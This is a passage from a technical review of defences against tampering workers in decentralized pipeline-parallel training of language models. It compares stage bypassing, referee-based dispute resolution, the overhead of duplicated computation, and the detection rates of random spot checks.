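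Bypassed devices don't update their weights, which affects their neighbours. Device 3 holds the copy of stage 2, so if device 2 updated stage 2 as usual, the original and the copy would no longer match. The same mismatch could arise between stage 4 and its copy on device 5.

| Device | Its own stage | Its copied layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stage 1 learns | None needed |
| 2 | Stage 2 stays fixed to match the copy on device 3 | None needed |
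| 3 | Stage 3 bypassed | Copy of stage 2 bypassed |
| 4 | Stage 4 bypassed | Copy of stage 3 bypassed |
| 5 | Stage 5 learns | Copy of stage 4 stays fixed to match the original |

One alert therefore stops three of the five stages from updating their weights in that iteration. Device 2 still passes a gradient back to stage 1, but it must skip its own optimizer step. Setting its weight gradient to zero would not be enough, because AdamW's running averages would still change the weights.

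The loss might be smaller if the server bypassed the suspects only for the microbatch that failed. Device 2 and the copy on device 3 could both leave that microbatch out of their sums and still make identical updates from the other three. Lu and colleagues do not discuss this option, and they describe the bypass only for alerts in the forward pass. By the time a gradient check fails, the training loss already depends on the suspects' layers, so the initiator would have to repeat the microbatch or discard it.

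### How well bypassing worked

Lu and colleagues tested the bypass on four language models under their forward attack, at an attack rate of 0.5. The table shows the final perplexities.

| Model and dataset | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, arxiv | 22.6 | 602 | 19.3 |
| OPT-350M, openwebtext | 41.4 | 3,564 | 34.9 |
| Bloom-560M, arxiv | 67.2 | 1,683 | 22.5 |
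| Bloom-560M, openwebtext | 122.3 | 3,985 | 61.7 |
| GPT2-1.5B, arxiv | 35.3 | 185 | 19.1 |
| GPT2-1.5B, openwebtext | 53.4 | 2,435 | 36.6 |
| Bloom-7B, arxiv | 59.1 | 818 | 27.9 |
| Bloom-7B, openwebtext | 102.9 | 3,077 | 52.6 |

The bypass clearly prevents the collapse. But all eight models also reached lower perplexity than the same models trained without an attack. Defending against the attack can't explain this, because a perfect defence would only match the clean run. The extra improvement has to come from something else the bypass does to training.

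Lu and colleagues suggest that leaving out layers reduced overfitting, as dropout, which they had switched off, would have done. The fixed stages may have had a similar effect, since much of the model did not learn in half the iterations and so had less chance to memorize the text. The clean runs had neither protection, and their perplexities fit this explanation. On arxiv, the clean Bloom-7B did only slightly better than Bloom-560M, a model of the same family with less than a tenth of the weights. With the bypass, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so some overfitting probably remained.

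The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much the bypass harms a well-tuned run. To measure this, Lu and colleagues could have trained a clean model with dropout, or stopped the clean runs before they overfitted. They could also have bypassed random pairs of stages with no attacker present. If that had improved perplexity as much, the gain would have been unrelated to security.

They also compared the bypass with repeating attacked iterations, using GPT2-1.5B and OPT-350M on wikitext2 and arxiv. Training loss was lower with the bypass at most points, which they take as evidence of faster convergence. However, a lower loss after the same number of steps is to be expected, because their plots leave out the attacked iterations but still count them as steps. If half of 3,000 steps were attacked, the repeating run would have made only 1,500 updates, while the bypassing run would have made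 3,000, half of them partial.

The plots also do not show time. A repeated attempt can stop as soon as the check fails, and a bypassed iteration skips two stages of work, so neither takes as long as a full iteration. The plots show only training loss, which cannot reveal overfitting. One clear advantage of repeating is that it makes the same updates as a clean run, in the same order, so it ends with the same model. A run with many bypasses produces a different model, which could be worse if the run was well tuned.

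### False alerts

The experiments did not include an attacker who raises false alerts, although the bypass makes this attack easy. If device 4 raises a false alert in every iteration, the server always bypasses stages 3 and 4, and stage 2 stays fixed. Stages 1 and 5 adapt to the bypass, and the initiator ends up with eight trained layers and twelve untrained ones, even though no false activation enters the model. If the initiator repeats iterations instead of bypassing stages, the same attacker stops the run.

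An attacker can also choose which neighbouring stage is bypassed along with its own. If device 3 tampers openly, device 4 correctly raises an alert and the server bypasses stages 3 and 4. If device 3 instead raises a false alert about device 2, the server bypasses stages 2 and 3.

If the attacker did both, device 3 would be the only suspect common to every alert. A careful attacker would stick to one method and leave the initiator with the same two suspects each time. The initiator could then move one of them to another stage and see where the next alert came from. With many workers per stage, random routing already pairs the attacker with different workers. If each stage has fifteen equally busy workers, the attacker's next alert has a 14 in 15 chance of involving a different honest partner. But counting alerts is unreliable when there are several attackers, because three malicious workers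 in stage 4 could all accuse the same honest worker in stage 3.

Removing both suspects avoids having to decide which one tampered. Gorbunov and colleagues let any participant eject another if it leaves too, and they use this rule against problems such as a refusal to send data. Each use removes at least one attacker and at most one honest participant. If seven of sixteen participants are malicious, one use leaves at worst six of fourteen, a slightly smaller share.

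In a single pipeline, this rule could destroy part of the model, because devices 3 and 4 hold the only two sets of stage 3's weights. The initiator would have to download those weights before ejecting the devices. And if an attacker could create new identities for free, it could keep sacrificing them to get honest participants ejected until few were left.

### Settling a dispute with a referee

When two results conflict and there is a single attacker, a third result can show which device is the attacker. *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (Gupta and Vaidya, 2019) applies this to data-parallel training with up to f attackers. Normally, f + 1 workers compute each gradient. If their results differ, f more workers compute it so that a majority vote can identify the attackers. The system then removes them, so it needs the extra computation in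 at most f iterations.

A trusted machine can replace the extra workers. *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2023) shows that s + 1 copies are enough against s attackers if the main node does s computations itself. For a single attacker, that means two copies and one trusted recomputation. In a pipeline, the initiator could run stage 3 itself after an alert, since it already has machines that run whole stages. But it would first have to download the stage's weights, which is slow over a home connection.

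Verde, a system by Arun and colleagues, greatly reduces the trusted party's work. If two providers start from the same state and get different results, they must have first diverged at some operation. A referee, who may be the client, finds that operation and reruns only it.

The referee first finds the training step at which the providers diverged. Suppose a run has 8,000 steps and each provider saved its state every 400. The providers send hashes of these twenty saved states, and the referee finds the first pair that differs. The providers then rerun the 400 steps before it, this time hashing their state every 20 steps. Another comparison narrows the dispute to 20 steps, and a third narrows it to one. Each provider has rerun 421 steps, or about 5 percent of the run.

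Within that step, the providers hash the inputs and outputs of every operation in the forward pass, the backward pass and the optimizer update. The referee finds the first operation whose records differ and decides the dispute according to the difference:

- If the providers recorded different operations or connections, the referee looks up the correct ones in the client's description of the model.
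- If they recorded different inputs, the referee traces the input to its source. This is either the saved state or an earlier operation on which both providers agreed, so only one of the inputs can match.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee gets the inputs from the providers and reruns the operation.

An honest provider always wins a dispute. If both providers are dishonest, the referee exposes one of them but may accept the other's false result. Honest providers must also produce bit-for-bit identical results, which is why Arun and colleagues built RepOps.

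Running everything twice at least doubles the computation, but a cryptographic proof that one provider had worked correctly would take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work itself. In a dispute, the providers can rerun less of the training if they store more saved states. With twenty saved states per level, they rerun less than 6 percent of the training and store a few hundred gigabytes of weights for an eight-billion-weight model. With a hundred, they rerun less than 1.1 percent but store a few terabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

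According to Gensyn's *Introducing Judge*, the company uses Verde in a system for evaluating models. Arun and colleagues leave pipeline parallelism to future work.

### Disputes in a pipeline

A pipeline that checks every microbatch would not need the search through earlier steps if devices 3 and 4 agreed on the weights before the iteration began. They can confirm this by exchanging hashes of stage 3's weights and optimizer state after every update. If they exchanged hashes less often, they would have to resolve a dispute about the weights by replaying earlier iterations, using the activations and gradients that had entered the stage. For four uncompressed microbatches, these come to about 670 megabytes per iteration, or 670 gigabytes for a thousand iterations.

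The two devices also have to agree on the input a₂, which the central server or device 2's signature can guarantee. After an alert, each device reruns stage 3 and sends the initiator a hash for every operation. The complete models that Yao and colleagues tested have between 1,000 and 5,000 operations, so the hashes for one stage would probably total less than 100 kilobytes. If the first difference is in the output of a multiplication by a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, the initiator has to download that matrix and the operation's input. Together they are about 190 megabytes, which takes less than eight seconds to download at 200 megabits per second. Neither device can send a different matrix or input, because both devices have already agreed on the hashes of these values.

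Training could continue with the server bypassing both suspects until the initiator decides. The initiator would then eject only the loser, so a malicious device could disrupt the run only once before it had to rejoin under a new name. Ejecting either device would not lose any stage's weights, because device 4 has a copy of stage 3 and device 5 has a copy of stage 4. But a referee would not help if devices 3 and 4 collude, because neither would raise a dispute.

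When honest devices agree only approximately, their hashes differ at almost every operation, so Yao and colleagues compare the numbers themselves. The provider divides the model into consecutive parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output differs by more than the measured thresholds. They repeat this within the chosen part until a single operation remains. With two parts per round, the search took 11 to 13 rounds and required the challenger to do 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of a forward pass. In tests on BERT-large, a smaller language model, using twelve or more parts per round reduced the search to about three rounds.

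The final decision is harder than in Verde because rerunning the operation gives a third, slightly different result. Yao and colleagues use either a theoretical error bound, which can be too loose, or a vote by a committee with an honest majority. In Lu and colleagues' setting, the trusted initiator could apply the measured thresholds itself.

Yao and colleagues also require a deposit from both sides, which the loser forfeits. A challenger that makes a false challenge therefore loses its deposit as well as wasting computation. This would discourage false alerts in a run that pays its participants, but volunteers donating computing time may be unwilling to put down money.

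A run without a trusted initiator would need another referee. Blockchain systems often give this role to a smart contract, a program that the network executes. But as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes, Verde's referee must hold the whole program and be able to multiply large matrices, which makes Verde unsuitable for smart contracts unless it is modified.

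## The cost in memory, computation and network traffic

Lu and colleagues did not measure the overhead of their check. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, the first version of their paper, acknowledges that the check takes extra GPU storage and slows training. The ICML version mentions only "additional training time". Neither version gives a figure. The ICML version also criticizes some crash-recovery systems for needing extra computing resources as a backup, saying this contradicts the purpose of decentralized training. Their own check also needs extra computing resources, and most of its overhead follows from the design.

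### Computation

Nearly all the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. For each multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two of about the same size, one for the activation gradient and one for the weight gradient. If a stage's forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, its backward pass takes about 2, so training takes about 3 units per microbatch. The table shows how throughput changes, assuming every device is always busy.

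| What the checker repeats | Work per device | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 100% |
| The forward pass | 4 | 75% |
| The forward pass and activation gradients | 5 | 60% |
| The forward pass, activation gradients and weight gradients | 6 | 50% |

Only the last row fits Lu and colleagues' design, because each copy must calculate its own updates to stay identical to the original. The 75 percent in the second row would apply only if the weights never changed, or if the copies could get new weights from a trusted source.

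Leaving out the gradient check would save almost no computation, since the backward pass that updates a copy also produces the activation gradient.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also put the throughput of full duplication at half that of their statistical monitor, at 6,483 tokens per second against 12,966. They present the comparison as conceptual, and the ratio is exactly half, so the lower figure is a calculation and not a measurement. In their arrangement, 160 of 320 workers train the model and the other 160 repeat the work. In Lu and colleagues' design, every device that holds a copy does both jobs, but the effect on throughput is the same.

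In a short pipeline, the operator can keep slightly more than half of the throughput it would have without copies by dividing the layers unevenly. Only stages 2, 3 and 4 of the five-stage pipeline have copies, so the total work rises by only 60 percent. Devices 1 and 2 hold no copies and spend much of their time waiting for the others. If the operator gave device 1 seven layers and devices 2 to 5 three, four, three and three, the busiest devices would process seven layers each, including copied ones, instead of eight. Throughput would rise from 50 to 57 percent of its level without copies. Since device 1 is trusted, the number of layers to check would also fall from twelve to ten.

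### Memory

With AdamW in 32-bit arithmetic, a device stores four numbers per weight (the weight itself, its gradient and the optimizer's two running averages), which take up 16 bytes. The usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers also takes 16 bytes per weight, because it keeps the weights in both formats.

At 16 bytes per weight, each stage of a seven-billion-weight model split evenly over six devices takes 18.7 gigabytes. A device that also holds a copy of its neighbour's stage needs 37.3 gigabytes. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model of this size, Bloom-7B, on a mix of four types of card.

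| Card | Memory | Holds one stage (18.7 GB) | Holds a stage and a copy (37.3 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A40 | 48 GB | Yes | Yes |
| V100 | 16 or 32 GB | Only the larger version | No |
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | Yes | No |
| Quadro RTX 5000 | 16 GB | No | No |

The smallest card could not hold even one stage, so the experiments must have used an optimizer that needs less memory, a smaller number format, or more layers on the larger cards. The listed settings do not include the optimizer. Plain gradient descent in 16-bit numbers needs only 4 bytes per weight, which would reduce a stage and its copy to 9.3 gigabytes.

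Most consumer cards would not have enough memory for the copies when used to train a model from scratch with AdamW. A seventh of the 8.6-billion-weight model that Avraham and colleagues describe takes 19.7 gigabytes at 16 bytes per weight, which just fits on a 24-gigabyte card. A copy raises this to 39.3 gigabytes. Avraham and colleagues could have avoided the extra memory use by having workers in the same stage check each other.

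In a single pipeline, the operator can make room for the copies by using smaller stages. Twelve devices could each hold a twelfth of the seven-billion-weight model and a copy of another twelfth in the same 18.7 gigabytes. Each device would do as much work as in the unchecked six-device pipeline, so throughput would recover. But doubling the number of machines would raise the rental price from $7.27 to $14.54 an hour, based on the $1.21 an hour that Dolatabadi and colleagues quote for a machine with a 24-gigabyte card. Activations would also cross eleven boundaries between stages instead of five.

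These figures leave out the intermediate results inside each stage, which a device must keep until the gradient comes back. Under GPipe, the device keeps them for every microbatch in the batch, and running a copy of another stage roughly doubles the amount. According to *Bamboo*, most of the extra GPU memory for redundant computation holds intermediate results, and the copied layers take up little of it.

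Bamboo moves the copy's intermediate results to CPU memory because it seldom needs them again. A gradient checker would have to bring them back in every iteration. It could instead discard them after the forward check and recompute them when the gradient arrives. The device would then do 7 units of work per microbatch instead of 6, and throughput would fall to 43 percent.

### Network traffic

In the forward pass, Lu and colleagues' check triples the data device 3 sends, because device 3 sends its output to two devices and its reported input to one. In the 8.6-billion-weight model, an uncompressed activation is 671 megabits and takes 6.7 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second, so the three transfers take 20 seconds.

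The reported input is the easiest traffic to cut. Rounding differences do not affect it, so device 3 can send a hash of a few dozen bytes instead, and traffic then doubles rather than triples. The gradient check allows a similar saving, but only if honest devices compute identical gradients.

The table counts transfers in both passes of the five-stage pipeline. The last column assumes that the devices compress everything a hundredfold, as Avraham and colleagues' system does.

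| Design | Full transfers per microbatch | Device 3's upload time | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 8 | 13 s | 0.13 s |
| Lu and colleagues' forward check | 14 | 27 s | 0.27 s |
| The same check mirrored in the backward pass | 20 | 40 s | 0.40 s |
| Both passes checked with one copy on the next device, and hashes of the reported inputs | 14 | 27 s | 0.27 s |
| The same, with hashes of the recomputed gradients | 11 | 20 s | 0.20 s |

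A device can send one microbatch while it works on another, so how much these transfers slow training depends on how long the computation takes. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If a card manages 50 trillion operations per second, it can process a microbatch of 4,096 tokens through a seventh of the 8.6-billion-weight model in about 0.6 seconds, or 1.2 seconds with a copy.

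Without compression, the network is therefore the bottleneck, and the forward check's additional transfers halve throughput while the recomputation adds no time. With compression, computation becomes the bottleneck, so the recomputation halves throughput and the additional transfers add almost no time. On a slow connection without compression, hashes would help more than a faster card, since the design in the last row would keep about two thirds of the original throughput.

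### Checking before or alongside the next stage

The throughput figures for computation assume that devices are always busy, but devices in a GPipe pipeline are idle for part of each batch. If a forward pass takes one time slot per stage and a backward pass takes two, each device in the five-stage pipeline is idle for 12 slots per batch, regardless of the number of microbatches. A copy needs three slots per microbatch, so with four microbatches its work takes exactly as many slots as the device has idle, while with sixteen only a quarter of the work could fit.

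The devices cannot use every gap, because a copy must also wait for its inputs. How much they can use depends on when the check runs. In Lu and colleagues' method, a device starts its own stage only after the check has passed.

Device 4 could start the check earlier and still follow this rule. It receives a₂ over the skip-level link at about the same time as device 3 does, so both devices can compute a₃ in parallel. Device 4 may already have its own result when device 3's output arrives.

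The fastest option is to run stage 4 as soon as a₃ arrives and leave the check for the next gap, which is safe if the check finishes before the weights change. The table gives the number of slots for one batch under each rule. These counts include the copies' backward passes, which each device runs after finishing its own, and exclude transfer times.

| When the check runs | 4 microbatches | 16 microbatches |
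|---|---|---|
| Never | 24 | 60 |
| After the output arrives, before the device's own stage | 34 (+42%) | 106 (+77%) |
| Started early, finished before the device's own stage | 31 (+29%) | 103 (+72%) |
| In the gaps, alongside the rest of the pipeline | 28 (+17%) | 99 (+65%) |

With four microbatches, running the checks alongside training avoids more than half of the delay they would otherwise cause. With sixteen, it helps much less because there is too little idle time for the extra work. Lu and colleagues used batches of four passages, with one passage per microbatch, so their pipeline had plenty of idle time. An operator who wants an efficient pipeline would use many more microbatches, and the duplicated computation would then add nearly its full running time to training.

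Newer schedules leave even less idle time. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) and *ZeroPP* (2024) split the backward pass in two. The previous stage needs only the activation gradient, so each device computes that first and saves the weight gradients for when it would otherwise be idle. Asynchronous schedules, such as the one that Snewin and Ajanthan describe, remove the wait at the end of each batch. A checked pipeline would gain little from either method because its devices already have enough work to keep them busy.

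The split still helps decide what a checker should do first. The checker can compute the copy's activation gradient promptly, so that the comparison is not late, and leave the weight gradients until just before the update. Postponing the weight gradients takes more memory. *Explicit State and Resource Contracts for Low-Precision Pipeline Parallel Training* (2026) explains that a device must keep the saved results for each postponed calculation while other microbatches pass through, and a device with a copy has two sets of them.

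*Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* also offers a way to check updates after making them. Ordinarily, all stages wait before each optimizer step until they know the size of the whole model's gradient and whether any stage has produced an invalid number. In the new schedule, each stage updates its weights using the partial information it has, then verifies the update when the complete information arrives and, if necessary, reverses and redoes it.

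The same method could give tampering checks more time. Every stage would update its weights provisionally, and the initiator would tell the stages to reverse the update if it received an alert. A malicious device might refuse, but its weights would then differ from those in the copy, and the next check would fail. If several replicas share their weight gradients, all of them would have to reverse the update.

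### What Bamboo measured

Among systems with measured costs, Bamboo is the closest to this design, although it was built to survive the loss of machines, not to detect attacks. It trains models on spot instances, which are cloud machines that cost less because the provider can take them back at any time. Each device runs the next stage's forward pass as well as its own.

Bamboo fits this extra forward pass into idle gaps that come partly from uneven stages. Later devices need less memory for intermediate results under its schedule, so the operator gives them more layers. This makes them slower, and earlier devices have to wait for them. In a test with the language model BERT on eight-stage pipelines, the gaps on the first four devices could hold the whole extra pass, and those on the last four could hold about 60 percent of it. Bamboo ran the rest alongside the device's normal work on a different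 microbatch.

Bamboo's developers compared three versions of it on BERT and on ResNet, an image classifier. The table shows how much longer an iteration took with each version than without Bamboo.

| What the copy does in every iteration | BERT | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| Forward pass only | 19.8% | 9.5% |
| Forward and backward passes | 71.5% | 64.2% |

The roughly 7 percent in the first row comes mainly from code that prepares for a takeover. Beyond that, the forward pass added 13 percentage points for BERT and 2 for ResNet, whose stages are more uneven and leave longer idle gaps. Running both passes reduced throughput to about 60 percent of normal, while devices with no idle time would be expected to drop to 50 percent.

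The low figures for the forward pass do not apply to a tampering check, even one that covers only activations, because the copy must still run the backward pass to update itself. In Bamboo, a copy could take its updates from elsewhere because the machines trust one another. Lu and colleagues' design also puts a copy on every device in the second half of the pipeline, where the idle gaps in the BERT test were too short, and none on the first two devices, which had enough idle time.

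Bamboo normally postpones the copy's backward pass until a machine is lost, which both neighbours notice because their network connections to it break. A gradient check cannot postpone that pass, because a device that sends false gradients stays connected, so the check belongs in the last row of the table.

Even the forward-only version needed about 1.5 times the usual GPU memory. The developers therefore recommend making pipelines 50 percent longer, with twelve devices instead of eight for BERT. A version that ran the backward pass every time would probably need more memory, since it could not leave the copy's intermediate results in ordinary memory.

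A newer test was less favourable to redundant computation. In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) trained a 500-million-parameter Llama model in six stages, with simulated delays between machines in five Google Cloud locations. When each device also ran the next stage's forward pass, the time per iteration rose from 91 to 151 seconds (65 percent). Bamboo's developers measured about the same increase for the forward and backward passes together.

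Two features of the test may explain the difference. To make room in memory, Blagoev and colleagues halved the size of the microbatches and doubled their number, so each stage sent twice as many messages over slow connections. They also ran twenty simulated machines on eight GPUs. When one simulated machine was idle, another may have been using the same GPU, which would have left the GPU with fewer idle periods to fill. Blagoev and colleagues do not separate these effects, but their result suggests that Bamboo's 20 percent should not be assumed to hold for a pipeline spread across the internet.

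Their test also shows that the overhead of redundant computation doesn't depend on how often stages fail. Training to the same loss took 420 hours with redundant computation, whether 5 or 16 percent of stages failed per hour. CheckFree+, their lighter alternative, which rebuilds a lost stage from its neighbours, took 355 hours at the lower failure rate and 461 at the higher one. A full tampering check is similar to redundant computation in this respect, since it adds work to every iteration even if nobody ever attacks.

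Bamboo's users could afford longer pipelines because a spot machine cost $0.92 an hour, compared with $3.06 for the same machine without the risk of losing it. Two spot machines would have cost $1.84 an hour, still less than one regular machine. Similarly, if full recomputation doubles the number of machines needed, using untrusted machines saves money only when each costs less than half as much as a trusted one that does the same work. Volunteers' idle gaming cards may well cost that little, but with a fixed number of volunteers, full recomputation would still cut the number of tokens a run trains on by about half.

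## Checking only some stages or some steps

An operator can avoid much of this overhead by recomputing only a sample of the work. Some false values will then get into training, so the sample has to be large enough to expose an attacker before they do lasting damage.

Sampling would save very little in Lu and colleagues' design, because the copied layers have to run the forward and backward passes in every iteration to keep their weights current. It saves more when each stage has many workers, because the other workers in a stage already have the right weights.

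### How long an attacker lasts

In this example, a pipeline has six devices, as in Lu and colleagues' experiments, with four untrusted stages in the middle. After each iteration, the initiator picks one of the four at random, and an honest checker reruns all of that stage's work from that iteration. The coverage q is then 1/4, and r is the attack rate.

The checker detects the attacker in a given iteration only if the attacker tampers and the initiator picks the attacker's stage. If these two events are independent and the check is exact, the probability is rq. The attacker survives T iterations with probability (1 − rq)ᵀ, so

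P(detection within T iterations) = 1 − (1 − rq)ᵀ,

and the mean wait is 1/(rq) iterations.

| Attack rate | Chance per iteration | Mean wait | 95% chance of detection by | 99% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.25% | 80 iterations | 239 | 367 |
| 0.3 | 7.5% | 13 | 39 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 17.5% | 6 | 16 | 24 |
| 1 | 25% | 4 | 11 | 17 |

An attacker who tampers less often goes undetected for longer but doesn't get more false values into training. The chance of going undetected through n tampered iterations is (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the coverage, regardless of the attack rate. With a coverage of 1/4, the attacker tampers four times on average, including the time the checker notices.

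Gorbunov and colleagues saw the same pattern in their experiment with an image classifier. When the seven attackers sent false gradients at every tenth step instead of every step, the attacks lasted about ten times as long, but their peak effect was smaller. One random check per step was then enough against every attack they tried.

The end of a run is vulnerable because an attacker who tampers only in the last five iterations has a 24 percent chance of escaping detection. The operator can prevent this by checking every stage for the last few hundred iterations, which adds little computation to a long run.

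The formula also assumes that attackers don't know in advance which stage the initiator will check, since an attacker who knew could tamper only when its own stage wouldn't be checked. The initiator should therefore draw the stage after the devices have published hashes of their inputs and outputs. It should also wait until then to ask device 2 for the input to stage 3, because the request would reveal to device 2 which stage was drawn. The devices have to keep their inputs and outputs until the draw.

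If one checker in five is an accomplice who reports nothing, the mean wait before detection at an attack rate of 0.3 rises from 13 iterations to 17.

In larger runs, the same number of checks gives much lower coverage. Dolatabadi and colleagues had 104 workers in their untrusted stages. With one random check per iteration, a worker who always tampered would be caught after 104 iterations on average, and a coverage of 1/4 would take 26 checks per iteration. Each worker also handles a smaller share of the training, so honest workers' values dilute its false ones.

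### Choosing which stages to check

An operator might prefer to check the same stage every time, since the checker would then need only that stage's layers. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to be in any of the four untrusted stages and has an attack rate of 0.3. In the first iteration, checking a fixed stage is as likely to catch the attacker as checking a random one, but over more iterations, random checks soon become more likely to have caught the attacker.

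| Iterations | Detection with a random stage each time | Detection with the same stage each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 54% | 24% |
| 39 | 95% | 25% |
| 100 | 99.96% | 25% |

If the checker always checks the same one of the four stages, it never detects an attacker in the other three, however long the run lasts. An attacker who can choose a stage will choose one of those three. Checking the stages in a fixed rotation is no better, because the attacker can work honestly in every fourth iteration, when its stage is checked, and tamper in the other three.

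It would make sense for random draws to pick a stage more often if tampering there did more harm, but the likely harm depends on the attack. The table counts the false values that result when one stage of the five-stage pipeline tampers with a single microbatch.

| Attacker's stage | False activation: false transfers (of 8) | False activation: false weight gradients (of 5) | False activation gradient: false transfers | False activation gradient: false weight gradients |
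|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

A false activation spreads a little further if it comes from an early stage, while a false activation gradient spreads further if it comes from a late one. How far an error spreads doesn't show how large it is.

Dolatabadi and colleagues have a theoretical argument for watching the early stages more closely. In a pipeline of p stages, suppose a worker in stage s changes its activation by a small amount δ. They estimate that the stage's weight gradient for that microbatch changes by at most Gₛ‖δ‖, where

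Gₛ = Kₛ × Lₛ₊₁ × Lₛ₊₂ × … × Lₚ.

Here Kₛ bounds how strongly the weights of stage s affect its output, and each L bounds how much a later stage can amplify a small change in its input. The product for an early stage has more L factors, so they expect early stages to be more vulnerable.

This is true only if the later stages amplify changes. In a six-stage pipeline where each stage multiplies a change by 1.5, a change made at stage 2 is about five times its original size by the end, while one made at stage 5 is 1.5 times its original size. If each stage instead multiplies a change by 0.8, the change from stage 2 ends up at 0.41 times its original size and the one from stage 5 at 0.8 times. The formula is also an upper limit for small changes to activations, and it does not cover false gradients or activations replaced with noise.

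There is little experimental evidence on whether the damage depends on which stage an attacker controls. Dolatabadi and colleagues spread their attackers over the untrusted stages and report only the combined damage. Ersoy and colleagues tried their backdoor in only one stage. An operator could measure the effect of position by tampering with one stage at a time in a short test run.

Those measurements would show how to divide the checks among the stages. If each act of tampering at stage i does harm hᵢ and the coverage of that stage is qᵢ, an attacker there does total harm of about hᵢ/qᵢ before detection. An attacker who can choose a stage will pick the one with the highest total, so the best defence sets coverage in proportion to hᵢ, which makes the total equal at every stage.

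For example, suppose each tampered iteration does 2 units of harm at one of four stages and 1 unit at any of the others. With equal coverage of 1/4, an attacker at the more harmful stage would do 8 units of harm. Coverage of 2/5 for that stage and 1/5 for each of the others reduces the worst case to 5 units. No stage gets zero coverage. Without measurements of the harm at each stage, equal coverage is the safest choice.

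### When checks make mistakes

The detection formula assumes that a check never makes a mistake. If honest devices round differently and the check has a tolerance, it will miss some tampering and flag some honest work. Four measures describe its performance:

- Recall is the share of tampered results that the check flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of honest results that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged results that really were false.
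- Accuracy is the share of all results that it judges correctly.

Precision depends on how common tampering is. If a share p of the checked results is false, the recall is R and the false-alarm rate is F, then

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

The table shows 10,000 checks with a recall of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

| False results | False results flagged | Honest results flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
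|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,970 | 70 | 98% | 99% |
| 750 | 743 | 93 | 89% | 99% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% | 99% |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 9% | 99% |

The row with 750 false results corresponds to one attacker among four stages with an attack rate of 0.3. When only 10 results in 10,000 are false, ten of every eleven alerts flag an honest device. Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because a check that never flagged anything would be 99.9 percent accurate in that case.

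Missed tampering is a smaller problem than false alarms, because an attacker who keeps tampering faces more checks. The mean wait for detection becomes 1/(rqR), so a recall of 50 percent doubles it from 13 iterations to 27. If 10 results in 10,000 are tampered with, a precision of 99 percent requires a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000.

Published precision figures usually come from experiments with many attackers. In one of Dolatabadi and colleagues' runs, 39 of the 104 workers in the untrusted stages were malicious. The reported recall of 92.3 percent and precision of 83.7 percent mean that their statistical monitor banned 36 malicious workers and 7 honest ones. If it had banned the same 7 honest workers in a run with a single attacker, its precision would have been at most 12.5 percent. However, it banned nobody in a run without attacks, so the attacks themselves probably caused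 many of the false alarms, and a single attacker might cause fewer.

An operator can reduce false alarms by repeating a failed check before acting on it. If errors in the two checks are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and precision in the table's last row rises from 9 to 91 percent. But rounding differences are not independent, since the same two models of card may disagree in the same way each time, so the repeat should use a different model of card.

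Gorbunov and colleagues have every participant repeat a disputed computation. If the results match the hash that the accused participant published, the others ban the accuser; otherwise, they ban the accused. This takes a lot of computation, but each accusation removes someone, so sixteen participants can make at most fifteen accusations. Honest machines must also produce identical results, because an honest participant whose GPU rounds differently would fail the test.

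### Random checks in practice

Gorbunov and colleagues also limit the harm an attacker can do before detection. They use a robust average to limit how much any one gradient can change the update, and random checks to limit how many times an attacker can send a bad gradient. Participants who act as validators skip their own training work for that step, so with two validators among sixteen participants, checking takes an eighth of the computing power.

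With a strict limit on each gradient, one validator per step was enough for the image classifier to recover from all but one of the tested attacks. In the remaining attack, the malicious participants coordinated to send gradients within the normal range of variation, and recovery took two validators. Looser limits left training more vulnerable to very large false gradients. Averaging cannot restrict a false activation in this way, so a pipeline has to rely more on random checks.

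Quinque and colleagues describe how IOTA initially checked participants' work by rerunning some of it at random. Participants who hold the same layers periodically share their weights and optimizer states. A validator then copies the state of one randomly chosen participant and, until the next full exchange, reruns that participant's forward and backward passes and compares the results. The validator updates its own copy of the weights as it goes, so it doesn't need new ones from the participant after every step.

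Macrocosmos' *Validating*, a guide from the company that runs IOTA, adds that the validator finally compares its own weights and optimizer state with those the participant uploaded. A participant that passes earns a score equal to the number of activations it processed in that interval, and this score counts towards its pay for a fixed period. A long period makes pay steadier but also lets bad participants stay longer, as Quinque and colleagues point out.

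Rerunning one participant's work could take up to an hour. If ten validators each checked one participant per hour in a run with 200 participants, they would check 5 percent of the participants each hour. Someone who cheated all the time would go uncaught for 20 hours on average.

Checking long intervals also lets attackers lower their risk. Suppose an attacker wants to falsify twenty microbatches. If validators checked 5 percent of all microbatches, chosen independently, the attacker would have a 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, chance of escaping detection. If they instead check 5 percent of intervals from start to finish, the attacker can falsify all twenty in one interval and have a 95 percent chance of escaping. Many short checks are therefore safer than a few long ones with the same total coverage, but validators need the correct weights for the start of each check.

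IOTA seems to have moved away from full reruns. Macrocosmos' *Scoring, Rewards & Kicking*, an undated page that appears to be more recent, doesn't mention them. It describes validators who score participants on several properties of their activations:

- whether a participant's activations are consistent from one step to the next
- whether they resemble the activations of other participants with the same layers
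- whether their size and structure fit genuine training
- whether they contain repetition or other signs of faked work

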